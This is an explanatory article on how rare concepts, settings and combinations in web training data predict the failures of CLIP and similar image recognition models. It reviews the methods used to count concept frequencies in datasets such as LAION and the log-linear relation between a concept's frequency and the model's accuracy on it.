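# How the frequency of concepts and settings in training data predicts image recognition failures

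## What does it mean for a concept to be rare in training data?

Image recognition software names what a picture shows. It learns from example pictures, today mostly gathered from the web, in which dogs and cars are common but most other things are rare. A concept is anything the software may have to recognise, usually a kind of object but sometimes a scene (an abbey) or an activity (brushing teeth). Its frequency is the number of training examples in which it appears. Models tend to recognise frequent concepts well and infrequent ones badly, and researchers have spent some fifteen years measuring this tendency and looking for ways to overcome it.

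The night snake, a small American snake, has become a common example of a rare concept. It is one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, the standard test collection for image recognition. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, averages 60 to 80% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on the version, but scores below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. They counted captions in LAION, a public web collection of captioned pictures, and found that the night snake was among the rarest ImageNet classes there. GPT-4V, a chatbot of that period that accepts pictures, also failed to recognise the snake, and the image generator DALL-E 3 failed to draw one.

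There is a large caveat. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a check of ImageNet's wildlife classes, found that 82% of the pictures labelled "night snake" show something else. A model that knew night snakes perfectly, and named every other animal correctly too, would score about 18% on those pictures. So CLIP did badly, but much of the gap between 10% and 70% belongs to the answer key. (The night snake is an extreme case. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, puts the overall share of wrong labels at about 12%.)

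Rarity probably contributed to the bad labels as well. *Bugs in the Data* found that 2 of 50 pictures labeled as black-footed ferrets, which are endangered and nocturnal, were correct. The image search behind ImageNet seems to have returned domestic ferrets, and annotators who lacked the expertise to tell the difference approved them. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) used a cleaned set of only 625 ImageNet classes. The set includes about 120 dog breeds but leaves out most wildlife, because even trained non-experts struggle to label it.

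But the failure persists even when the labels are good. For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a test from 290 of the least frequent concepts they could find, such as wormsnake, eggnog and tropical kingbird, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, even though choosing from 290 names should be easier than choosing from ImageNet's 1,000.

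### Two ways to learn a class

A supervised classifier starts from a fixed list of classes. People collect pictures for each class and label them; ImageNet has 1.28 million such training pictures. The network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into one score per class. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the label and adjusts the network's weights so that the right class would score a little higher and the others a little lower. After many passes through the data, training stops, and the class with the highest score becomes the classifier's answer for any new picture. A classifier with the thousand ImageNet classes can't identify a mangosteen, because mangosteen isn't one of those classes.

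CLIP is an image-text model trained without a list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with the text that came with it. One network turns the picture into a vector (a list of numbers that marks a point in a space), and another turns the text into a vector in the same space. Each training step takes N = 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every picture with every text, which makes N², or about a billion, combinations. The algorithm then adjusts the networks to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. If enough of the texts that mention jellyfish come with pictures of jellyfish, the vectors for the word and the pictures end up close together.

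To classify with CLIP, one writes each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a night snake", and lets the text network turn each text into a vector. The picture's similarity to class k is s_k, and the model converts the similarities into probabilities:

p_k = exp(t · s_k) / Σ_j exp(t · s_j)

Here t is a scaling factor that the model learned in training, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. The model predicts the class with the largest p_k.

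To be classified correctly, a picture of a night snake has to match the text "night snake" more closely than it matches any other class name. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) puts the night snake in a group of fifteen snakes and lizards that are not green, including the hognose snake, the king snake and the sidewinder. The text vector also has to represent the class, which a supervised classifier learns from labelled pictures. If the words "night snake" accompanied only a few pictures in training, the model had few examples from which to learn where that vector should be.

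### What "zero-shot" means

Radford and colleagues called this way of classifying "zero-shot". Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training pictures. That is about as accurate as ResNet-50, a well-known supervised network trained on all of them.

In computer vision, "zero-shot" already meant recognising categories that the model had never seen. Radford and colleagues explicitly used the term more broadly, for datasets the model had not trained on. Udandarao and colleagues object that the successes of such models come largely from test concepts that were already in the pretraining data (the big web collection on which a model first trains), and so should not be called "zero-shot generalization".

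The facts make the objection hard to dismiss, and a footnote in the CLIP paper strengthens it. OpenAI collected its 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, which included every entry in WordNet, a dictionary of English concepts. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so "night snake" should have been one of the queries. Although OpenAI did not train CLIP on ImageNet, it did search for pictures of every ImageNet class.

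In its narrower sense, zero-shot classification means assigning an image to one of several named classes without training on labelled examples for that task. The model's pretraining data usually still includes some examples of the concept.

Removing a concept completely from training data takes some effort. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes experiments that held concepts out by deleting every training pair whose text named them or whose picture probably showed them. The picture filter still occasionally missed two concepts, "tooth brush" and "volcanic", and less direct leaks may remain. The language half of the LLaVA model in those experiments also recognised the held-out concepts in writing. "Unseen" therefore means that a model was trained without pictures of a concept, though it may have learned about the concept from text.

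### The long tail

When the concepts in a large collection are ranked by frequency, a few typically have huge counts (the head), followed by many with small counts (the tail). The figures below are invented, but their distribution is realistic.

| Concept | Pictures (invented) | Share of all pictures | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1,000,000 | 70.7% | 6.0 |
| car | 300,000 | 21.2% | 5.5 |
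| bicycle | 100,000 | 7.1% | 5.0 |
| teapot | 10,000 | 0.7% | 4.0 |
| accordion | 3,000 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| ocarina | 300 | 0.02% | 2.5 |
| wormsnake | 100 | 0.007% | 2.0 |
| night snake | 30 | 0.002% | 1.5 |

On an ordinary metre-high bar chart, the teapot's bar would be one centimetre tall and the night snake's 0.03 millimetres. The bars for the lower half of the table would be too short to see. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 30 to 300 takes as much room as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000, and all eight concepts are visible.

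A logarithmic scale also fits how examples seem to matter. Adding a thousand pictures multiplies the supply of night snake images by 34 but makes almost no difference for dogs. Researchers nearly always put frequency on a logarithmic axis when they plot accuracy against it, because the relation is then close to a straight line.

Many real collections follow a power law, at least roughly. The r-th most common concept has a count of about C / r^a, where C and a are constants. Since log(count) = log C − a · log r, plotting count against rank gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When a = 1 (Zipf's law, a pattern known from word frequencies), the tenth most common concept appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth appears a thousandth as often.

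The curve has no clear boundary between head and tail. Parashar and colleagues call the least frequent 20% of a dataset's classes the tail and the rest the head. This cutoff is convenient, but it makes "tail" relative to the list of classes. In the table, it would include only the last one or two rows and leave out the teapot, which has just a hundredth as many pictures as the dog. Rarity is much more widespread when measured against the size of the dataset. Udandarao and colleagues found that over two-thirds of their concepts appeared at almost negligible frequencies in the pretraining datasets they examined.

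### Four things that can be rare

The night snake is a rare class because few training pictures contain one in any form. But a model can also fail on a common class when something else about the picture is rare, and counting class names won't reveal this.

A common class can include rare subtypes, such as articulated buses, the long ones with a joint in the middle. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, made this point about buses and about people, who mostly stand but can take many unusual poses. Giving every class the same number of pictures doesn't fix this, because a dataset with a thousand buses may still hold only a handful of articulated ones.

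A common object can appear in a rare setting, which includes the background, the place, the viewpoint and anything else that surrounds or accompanies the object. A model may fail to recognize an ordinary city bus standing in a river, because models often learn an object together with its usual surroundings. When *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* cropped ImageNet pictures down to the object, supervised classifiers lost up to 33% of their accuracy, which indicates that they had been relying on the surroundings. Multimodal language models (language models that also take pictures as input) held up much better. This is only indirect evidence about cases like the bus, since cropping removes a familiar setting rather than adding a strange one.

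A combination of objects can be rare even when neither object is. Parashar and colleagues note that web pictures of keyboards often also show a mouse and a computer. Pictures of a keyboard next to a jellyfish are rare. Combinations overlap with settings, since one object can be part of another's surroundings. They deserve their own name because each object is a concept with its own count, which makes it possible to calculate how often the two would appear together by chance. If two concepts appear in f₁ and f₂ of N pictures and occur independently, the expected number of pictures showing both is f₁ · f₂ / N. If each appears in 10,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million, the expected number is 0.25, so most likely no picture shows both. The 4,029 concepts that Udandarao and colleagues compiled form about 8.1 million pairs, so nearly all of these pairs must be rare or absent in a collection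 of that size.

The difference matters when trying to fix the problem with more data. Searching for images of night snakes will turn up some, but another million images of buses from the web will mostly show ordinary buses on ordinary streets.

### Where the idea came from

In the early 2010s, researchers trained object detectors (programs that find and name the objects in a picture) on labelled collections that were tiny by present standards. They could see by counting that most classes were short of examples. Salakhutdinov, Torralba and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Learning to Share Visual Appearance for Multiclass Object Detection*, worked on letting classes share common visual features. Lim, Salakhutdinov and Torralba, in *Transfer Learning by Borrowing Examples for Multiclass Object Detection*, observed that many classes still had few examples even though datasets kept growing. Their method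 let each class borrow pictures from other classes and transform them to fit, so pictures of armchairs could help train a sofa detector.

Zhu and colleagues counted objects in SUN, a collection of scene photographs, and found that their frequencies appeared to follow a power law, with windows and people among the most common and coffins and ziggurats among the rarest. They then applied the same idea to variation within a single class. Their method built a template from each training example, retrained it on the examples most similar to it, and kept the set of templates that recognised objects best. For cars, retraining on 50 similar examples raised average precision, a standard detection score, from 25% to 42%. The groups of examples used to train the final templates were long-tailed, with a few large groups and many small ones, although the method didn't require this. An image could belong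 to several groups, so templates for rare kinds of bus could be trained partly on images of common ones.

By the end of the 2010s, some dataset builders had stopped trying to give every category a similar number of examples. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick set out to annotate over a thousand categories in 164,000 images for *LVIS*, and they kept the long tail of rare categories that occurs in natural images.

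Another way to get more examples of rare concepts is to collect far more data from the web. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Conceptual 12M*, loosening the filters behind an earlier collection of 3.3 million picture-text pairs to get 12.4 million. Mentions of "mangosteen" rose from 0 to 212, "sumo" from 1 to 661, and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901. Because the collection grew less than fourfold, size alone can't explain these increases, and much of the gain came from the looser filters. The larger collection made many rare words more common but also added new rare ones, and the average number of uses per distinct word fell from about 805 to 370.

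OpenAI tried to balance CLIP's training data by capping each of its 500,000 queries at 20,000 image-text pairs. The cap limited common concepts but couldn't supply pictures of rare ones that people had never put online. Parashar and colleagues examined the query statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model whose data followed the same recipe. The average query yielded about 1,200 pairs, and over half yielded fewer than 50, including "gyromitra" (a fungus) and "poke bonnet" (a hat).

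In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) report that vision-language models still struggle with rare objects, and attribute this to the objects' scarcity in pretraining data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, two multimodal language models released in 2025, recognise an emotion more accurately when the word for it is more common, in both English and Chinese.

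## How is a concept's frequency counted in a dataset of millions of images?

In a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, a class's frequency can be found by counting its labels. Images collected from the web have no labels, only the text people put next to them, and people call the same shoe a sneaker, a trainer or a running shoe. The images are also hard to process in bulk because they take up so much storage. Those in LAION-400M, a version of LAION with 400 million image-text pairs, take up about 10 terabytes, while the text takes up about 60 gigabytes. Two procedures published in 2024 estimate the counts automatically, one from the text alone and the other from the text and images together.

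### Counting from captions

Parashar and colleagues counted concepts using only the captions. They asked ChatGPT for common ways of referring to each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger". A program then searched the captions for any of these names. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the search took five hours and found 400 million matching captions in LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs.

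Some of these matches are wrong. A search for "tiger" also returns captions about tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods. The method therefore used a second language model, Llama 2, to check whether the word in each caption matched a given definition (for "tiger", a large striped Asian cat). The concept's frequency is the number of captions left after this filter.

The filter depends on a good definition. "Samoyed" can mean a white dog or a member of a Siberian people, and only the dog is an ImageNet class. Parashar and colleagues downloaded 32 image-text pairs per concept and adjusted the definitions until precision (the share of accepted captions that were about the concept) exceeded 85%. This check is fairly weak because they measured precision on the same pairs they used to choose the definitions, and with 32 pairs a result of 85% is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The check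 also doesn't detect relevant captions that the search missed.

### Counting from captions and pictures

Udandarao and colleagues took their 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For classification tests, the concepts are the class names. For tests of image search and image generation, they are the nouns in the captions or prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" contributes "man" and "hat". Concepts that appeared in fewer than five test examples didn't make the list. The counting then has three steps:

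1. Software reduces the caption words to their dictionary forms ("snakes" becomes "snake") and builds an index from each word to the captions containing it. For a name of several words, it looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that contain all of them.
2. RAM++, a model that checks a picture against a list of concepts, estimates the probability that each concept is present. It works from short descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the concepts. A probability of 0.7 or more counts as a match. Udandarao and colleagues also tried 0.5 and 0.6, but these let in more pictures that fitted the concept badly.
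3. The concept's frequency is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the picture match.

Tagging the images takes a lot of computing time. For LAION-400M, it took 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine, and building the caption index took another 7,200 hours on a CPU server.

### One concept, two counts

The table below uses "cash machine", an ImageNet class, as an example. The captions and pictures are invented, and the last two columns assume that the language model and the tagger make no mistakes.

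| Caption | Picture | Counted from captions and synonyms? | Counted from caption words and picture tags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine outside a bank | a cash machine | yes | yes |
| New ATM at the station | a cash machine | yes | no, the caption lacks the words "cash" and "machine" |
| Diving watch, water resistant to 5 ATM | a watch | no, Llama 2 discards it | no |
| Coffee machine, cash only | a coffee machine | no, the words aren't next to each other | no, the words match but the picture doesn't |
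| Our street in the rain | a street with a cash machine in a wall | no | no, the picture matches but the caption doesn't |
| Cash machine fees to rise | a politician | yes | no, the picture doesn't match |

Three of the six pictures show a cash machine. The caption method also counts three, but only because it makes two errors that cancel out, including the politician picture and missing the street picture. The combined method makes no false matches here, but it counts only one of the three real examples.

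The second row probably matters most in practice. Parashar and colleagues found "ATM" ten times as often as "cash machine" in LAION. If both terms always meant the machine, a search for both would find eleven times as many captions as a search for "cash machine" alone. The real ratio is smaller because "ATM" has other meanings, such as the pressure rating on a diving watch, but a factor of ten is already a full step on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The count for a concept with only one common name would hardly change, so switching methods can change which concepts look rare.

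It isn't obvious which count is better. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with particular names, so captions containing those names are presumably the most useful training examples. But pictures captioned with another name, such as "ATM", should still help the model learn what the object looks like.

### What the counts revealed

The 290 rare concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' test had a median count of 97.5 in LAION-400M, so half of them matched fewer than 100 of its 400 million image-text pairs.

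Udandarao and colleagues also measured how often captions and pictures disagree. They called a pair misaligned if none of the concepts found in the caption were also found in the picture. They then looked at 200 random pairs from each of four datasets and judged whether each caption was irrelevant to its picture.

| Dataset | No shared concept | Irrelevant caption (200 pairs, judged by people) |
|---|---|---|
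| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M (Conceptual 12M) | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The two columns agree quite well, which is a bit surprising because the automatic test is crude. A caption about something outside the 4,029 concepts counts as misaligned even if it describes the picture perfectly, while one shared word such as "man" is enough for a pair to pass. YFCC-15M comes from Flickr, where captions often describe the occasion rather than the contents of a photo, and its makers didn't filter the text for quality. LAION-400M's makers filtered their pairs with CLIP, which may explain some of its low figure but not all of it, since LAION-Aesthetics comes from the same family and has nearly three times the rate.

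Concept frequencies were similar across datasets. The correlation between two datasets' frequencies ranged from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation. Udandarao and colleagues take this as a sign that the web itself has a long tail of rare concepts, which any dataset collected from it will share.

There is something odd about these correlations, though. CC-3M correlates at 0.96 with YFCC-15M, which correlates at 0.97 with CC-12M, yet CC-3M and CC-12M correlate at only 0.79. For ordinary correlations over the same set of concepts, this is impossible. If r₁₂ and r₂₃ are the first two values, the third must satisfy

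r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂ · r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

which gives at least 0.86 here. Perhaps each calculation left out the concepts missing from one of the two datasets, so that the sets differed. The general finding of similarity probably survives, but the exact values deserve some caution. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.63 means that one dataset's frequencies account for only about 40% of the variance in the other's. And if the calculation used raw counts rather than logarithms, a few very common concepts would dominate it, and it would say little about the tail.

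### Where the counts go wrong

Nobody has a complete, correct list of what 400 million pictures show, so the estimated counts can't be checked against true ones. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't accurately measure their method's precision or recall (the share of real examples it finds). They also note that captions often omit things visible in the picture. Adding a tagger only partly helps, because the combined method still requires the caption to name the concept.

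Some of the resulting zero counts are implausible. Udandarao and colleagues list the red-necked grebe, a widespread waterbird, with a count of zero in LAION-400M, possibly because their index was built around nouns and "red-necked" is an adjective. The largest CLIP model they tested that was trained on that dataset averaged about 60% accuracy on zero-count concepts, no worse than on concepts with one to ten examples, so many of these concepts probably did appear in training. In CC-3M, which is less than a hundredth of the size, models averaged about 5% on zero-count concepts, so the zeros there seem more plausible. Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main analysis because the estimates are noisy.

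Searching for a concept's name can count too many images or too few. A search for "watch", "bear", "fly" or "bridge" counts every meaning of the word. A search also misses images when people rarely write the name in full. Parashar and colleagues found few pictures for car classes such as "Audi S6 Sedan 2011", even after they accepted partial names. A car's owner might just write "my new Audi". Counting by meaning instead of spelling would avoid some of these errors. *Concept-pedia*, by Ghonim, Bejgu and colleagues, presents a large image-text resource organised by synsets (sets of words that share one meaning), but it doesn't supply the missing labels for LAION.

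The tagger is a more worrying source of error because it is also an image recognition model. If RAM++ learned rare concepts badly, it may miss them more often than common ones, which would make them seem even rarer than they are. The strict 0.7 threshold would make this worse, since it reduces false detections but increases missed ones.

### Larger annotated datasets

In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2026), Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues began with 19,261 candidate concepts, nearly five times as many as in the 2024 count. They released DataConcept, a set of 128 million image-text pairs from the web with concept labels, confidence scores and boxes marking where each object is.

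With so many similar names in its vocabulary, RAM++ began to assign far too many tags. The supplement to *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* includes a snake picture for which the tagger proposed more than thirty kinds of snake at the old threshold of 0.7, among them the black mamba, the puff adder and the taipan. For a picture of a man with a fish, it proposed tuna, blue marlin, Atlantic halibut and coelacanth. A tagger can therefore also inflate the counts of rare concepts. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the snake picture still had over fifteen kinds of snake, and many more pictures had no tags at all.

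Ghosh and colleagues settled on 0.75 and added a second check. They gave the remaining tags to GroundingDINO, a model that draws boxes around named objects in a picture, and kept only the concepts it boxed with enough confidence. They ran it at four image sizes and merged the boxes. Of the 19,261 candidate concepts, 12,253 appear in the final annotations. Some of the other 7,000 or so may be absent from the pictures, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their strict procedure leaves extremely rare concepts underrepresented, so a low count in DataConcept is weaker evidence than a high one.

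Concepts can also be counted without captions. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes using a CLIP-style model to help select 85 million image-text pairs for training. The model turned every picture and concept name into a vector, and each picture received the K concepts whose vectors were closest to its own. Pictures with rarer concepts then had a higher chance of selection. This method works even when captions are useless or missing. But every picture gets K concepts, however many it shows. The assignments also depend on the quality of the model's vectors, and the model may have seen too few examples of a rare concept to represent it well.

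### When the training data is secret

Counting concepts requires access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Researchers usually count in an open dataset instead and assume that the unpublished one is similar. Parashar and colleagues did this for CLIP and MetaCLIP, using counts from LAION, and found roughly the same relation between frequency and accuracy as for models trained on LAION. Concept frequencies are correlated across datasets, which gives some reason to expect this result.

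The assumption is less likely to hold for newer models. A developer may balance the data by concept, as the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 team did, or replace the captions. Ghosh and colleagues had a language model write a new caption for each of their 128 million pictures, using the list of detected concepts. Rewriting captions on that scale changes how often each word appears with a picture, and counts from LAION's original captions wouldn't reflect that change.

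Word frequencies in books are an even more indirect substitute. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* used Google Books Ngram, a database of word frequencies in printed books, on the reasoning that words written more often also accompany more pictures on the web. Across eleven emotions, the correlation between a word's frequency in English books and the model's F1 score for that emotion (which combines precision and recall) was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. With Chinese books, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75.

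With only eleven emotions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.37 to 0.94 by the standard approximation, so the relation could be weak or very strong. Books also use many of these words for things other than faces. "Neutral", one of the eleven labels, often describes countries, colours or electrical wires.

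## How closely does accuracy follow frequency?

For CLIP models, the usual answer is a formula with two constants:

accuracy(c) = a + b · log₁₀ f(c)

Here c is a concept, f(c) is its frequency, and accuracy(c) is the percentage of test pictures of c that the model names correctly. The constant a is the predicted accuracy for a concept with one training example, since log₁₀ 1 = 0. The constant b is the number of percentage points that accuracy gains with each tenfold increase in frequency. Researchers call the relation log-linear because accuracy plotted against the logarithm of frequency forms a straight line.

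If a = 50 and b = 6, a concept with 100 examples gets 62% accuracy and one with 10,000 gets 74%. Another 100 examples would add 1.8 percentage points for the rarer concept and about 0.03 for the more common one.

The formula can't hold everywhere, because accuracy stops at 100%. It also describes averages much better than it describes single concepts.

### Supervised classifiers

The frequencies in a labelled dataset are known exactly. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, used pictures from eBird, a website where birdwatchers record what they see. They built training sets in which every species had the same number of pictures, and trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on each set. For any one species, each photographer's pictures went into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the network couldn't score well by recognising a photographer's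 garden.

| Species | Training pictures per species | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 33.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 87.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 96% |

The number of species falls as the number of pictures rises, so part of the improvement comes from an easier choice. It is probably a small part, since a tenfold increase in species raised the error only slightly. (The 96% is also less exact than it looks. The test had 300 pictures, and the network got 12 of them wrong.)

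Van Horn and Perona summarise their results differently from the log-linear formula. Each tenfold increase in pictures at least halved the error rate, which means that

error(f) = k · f^(−β), with β at least log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30

where k is a constant. Going from 10 to 100 pictures per species added 38 points of accuracy. Halving the remaining 28.5% error would add about 14 points, and halving it again would add about 7. Under the log-linear formula, every step would add the same number of points. The two curves can look alike over a few tenfold steps in the middle of the range, so a roughly straight plot doesn't show which one is right. They come apart near the top, where the log-linear formula eventually predicts impossible accuracies.

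The bird pictures can also be used to check whether f(c) should be the concept's own count. Adding pictures of common species improved accuracy on rare ones only slightly, even though a rare sparrow, for example, shares many features with common sparrows. Van Horn and Perona used sets of 1,000 species in which most species had 10 pictures and a minority had 1,000. Accuracy on the rare species was 34.2% in one such set and 38.6% in another, compared with 33.2% when all species had 10. The network may have already learned most of what birds have in common from ImageNet.

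### CLIP models

Udandarao and colleagues measured the relation for ten CLIP models, using 17 classification datasets and two datasets for image search. (The other eight of their 27 test datasets were for image generators.) For each model they did the following:

1. They calculated the model's score on every concept, leaving out concepts with a count of zero.
2. They sorted the concepts into bins along a logarithmic frequency axis and averaged the scores within each bin.
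3. They discarded bins that held very few concepts.
4. They connected the averages in a line, calculated its Pearson correlation (which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line) and tested whether the correlation was statistically significant.

The averages rose roughly in a straight line for all ten models. They still did when Udandarao and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts, put the zero-count concepts back in, or counted concepts from captions alone or pictures alone. The pattern also held for SLIP and CyCLIP, two modified ways of training CLIP, and for search tasks in which the model has to find the picture that belongs to a caption or the caption that belongs to a picture.

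Udandarao and colleagues also give the average classification accuracy in each frequency range. We can estimate b from these averages by dividing the total rise in accuracy by three, the number of tenfold steps in frequency. The last column below shows the result. RN stands for ResNet and ViT for vision transformer, two kinds of image network. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B.

| Training data | Network | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Approximate b |
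|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | RN50 | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 10.1 |
| CC-3M | ViT-B-16 | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.1 |
| CC-12M | RN50 | 21.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% | 50.4% | 9.6 |
| CC-12M | ViT-B-16 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | RN50 | 19.6% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| YFCC-15M | RN101 | 22.1% | 25.7% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 7.0 |
| YFCC-15M | ViT-B-16 | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
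| LAION-400M | ViT-B-32 | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 |

Accuracy rises at every step in every row, even though the counts are noisy. The first step is the smallest in nine of the ten rows. For the largest LAION-400M model, the steps are 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points. Counting errors could make the first step smaller. If the counting procedure finds only 5 examples of a concept that really has 500, that concept lands in the lowest bin and raises the bin's average accuracy.

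The constant a varies far more than b. A ViT-B-16 network trained on CC-3M averages 39% accuracy on concepts with thousands of examples, while the same network trained on LAION-400M averages 52% on concepts with fewer than ten. A concept's count is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless one also knows which dataset it comes from. Undercounting in LAION-400M probably explains some of the difference. The rest may come from what the model learns from other concepts, since a model trained on a hundred times more pictures has more chances to learn the shapes and textures that rare things share with common ones. The bird experiments showed very little benefit of this kind, but they were much smaller.

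A larger network also seems to raise the intercept a without changing the slope b. Of the models trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 has nearly three times as many parameters as ViT-B-32 and scores about 12 points higher in every frequency range. Three networks are too few to confirm this, and Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question.

How much can a concept's count tell us about that one concept? Less than the plots suggest, because averaging hides the scatter. Here is an example with invented numbers. Let b be 6, let the logarithms of the frequencies have a standard deviation of 1, and let the accuracy of single concepts scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation across single concepts is then

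6 / √(6² + 25²) ≈ 0.23

If each bin averages 100 concepts, the scatter shrinks to 25/√100 = 2.5 points, and the correlation across bins is about

6 / √(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92

Both numbers describe the same data. A high correlation between binned averages means that the trend is real and close to linear, but the count for a single concept, such as "ocarina", may still be a poor predictor of how well the model recognises it.

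### The dip at high frequencies

For the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dips for some of the most common concepts, those with more than about 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues examined these concepts and suggest two reasons. Many of the names, such as "bar", "park" and "wave", have several meanings, which inflates their counts. Others are very broad. A test picture of the class "dog" can show any dog, so the score depends heavily on which pictures the test contains. The confidence intervals are also much wider at high frequencies than at moderate ones, so part of the dip could be noise.

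These explanations are plausible, but Udandarao and colleagues didn't test them by, for example, removing the ambiguous names and redrawing the plots. Their list of very frequent concepts also includes "cucumber", "laptop" and "lipstick", which are neither ambiguous nor especially broad. If the explanations are right, the dip comes from how people count concepts and write tests, and more data on a concept doesn't make a model worse at recognising it.

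### Image generators

Udandarao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 24 image generators trained on LAION-Aesthetics. Each generator produced four images for every prompt in eight test sets. One program rated how attractive the images were, and CLIP rated how well they matched the prompts. Both ratings tended to rise with the frequency of the prompt's concepts, though less clearly than CLIP's accuracy did.

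This is weaker evidence than the classification results, because an attractive picture can show the wrong thing and the CLIP ratings are partly circular. CLIP is worse at recognising rare concepts, so it may give a low rating to an accurate picture of an ocarina. Human ratings from an earlier evaluation would avoid both problems, but their trends were inconsistent.

Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 360 public figures whose names appeared in the training captions with varying frequency and used the model to generate a "headshot of" each one. Six volunteers compared the results with real photographs and scored them 1 for a correct likeness, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. The average score rose log-linearly with the number of captions that named the person. I trust these scores more than the automatic ratings, if only because the volunteers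 judged whether each picture showed the right person.

### Head and tail accuracy

A simpler way to express the relation is to compare average accuracy on the tail, again the least frequent 20% of classes, with average accuracy on the rest. Parashar and colleagues did this for two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 network, one trained on LAION-400M and one on LAION-2B.

| Training data | Test | Head | Tail | Gap in points |
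|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% | 9.6 |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet | 68.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | average of nine datasets | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 |
| LAION-2B | average of nine datasets | 68.6% | 58.4% | 10.2 |

The gaps are smaller than the night snake example might suggest. The model correctly identifies more than half the images in a typical tail class. Some of the ImageNet gap may also come from wrong labels, if the badly labelled wildlife classes are concentrated in the tail.

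With five times as much data, the head gained about 3 points and the tail about 6. If every concept became five times as frequent, the log-linear formula with a fixed b would predict the same gain for each, b · log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7b. The tail gained more, so the line must have become flatter. This is consistent with b being lower for LAION-400M than for the two Conceptual Captions datasets, CC-3M and CC-12M. It also means that a slope measured on one dataset is an unreliable guide to the slope on a much larger one.

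### "Let It Wag!", a test of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a test of 290 rare concepts. It has 130,000 pictures, 448 for each concept, which they collected from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing. They used only pictures from after January 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They also removed near-duplicates and the 5% of pictures that looked least like the others. Removing these outliers should make the test easier, so odd photographs probably don't explain the low scores.

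The concepts are rare only in comparison with the others that Udandarao and colleagues counted. They include the eel and the ladle, and the most frequent have 9,489 matching pairs in LAION-400M.

The paper's text describes accuracy up to 20 points below ImageNet, but its full results show much larger drops. Across the 40 CLIP models, the gap runs from 11.5 to 36.8 points, and for 26 of the models it exceeds 20. Here are some of the scores:

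| Network | Training data | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's private data | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
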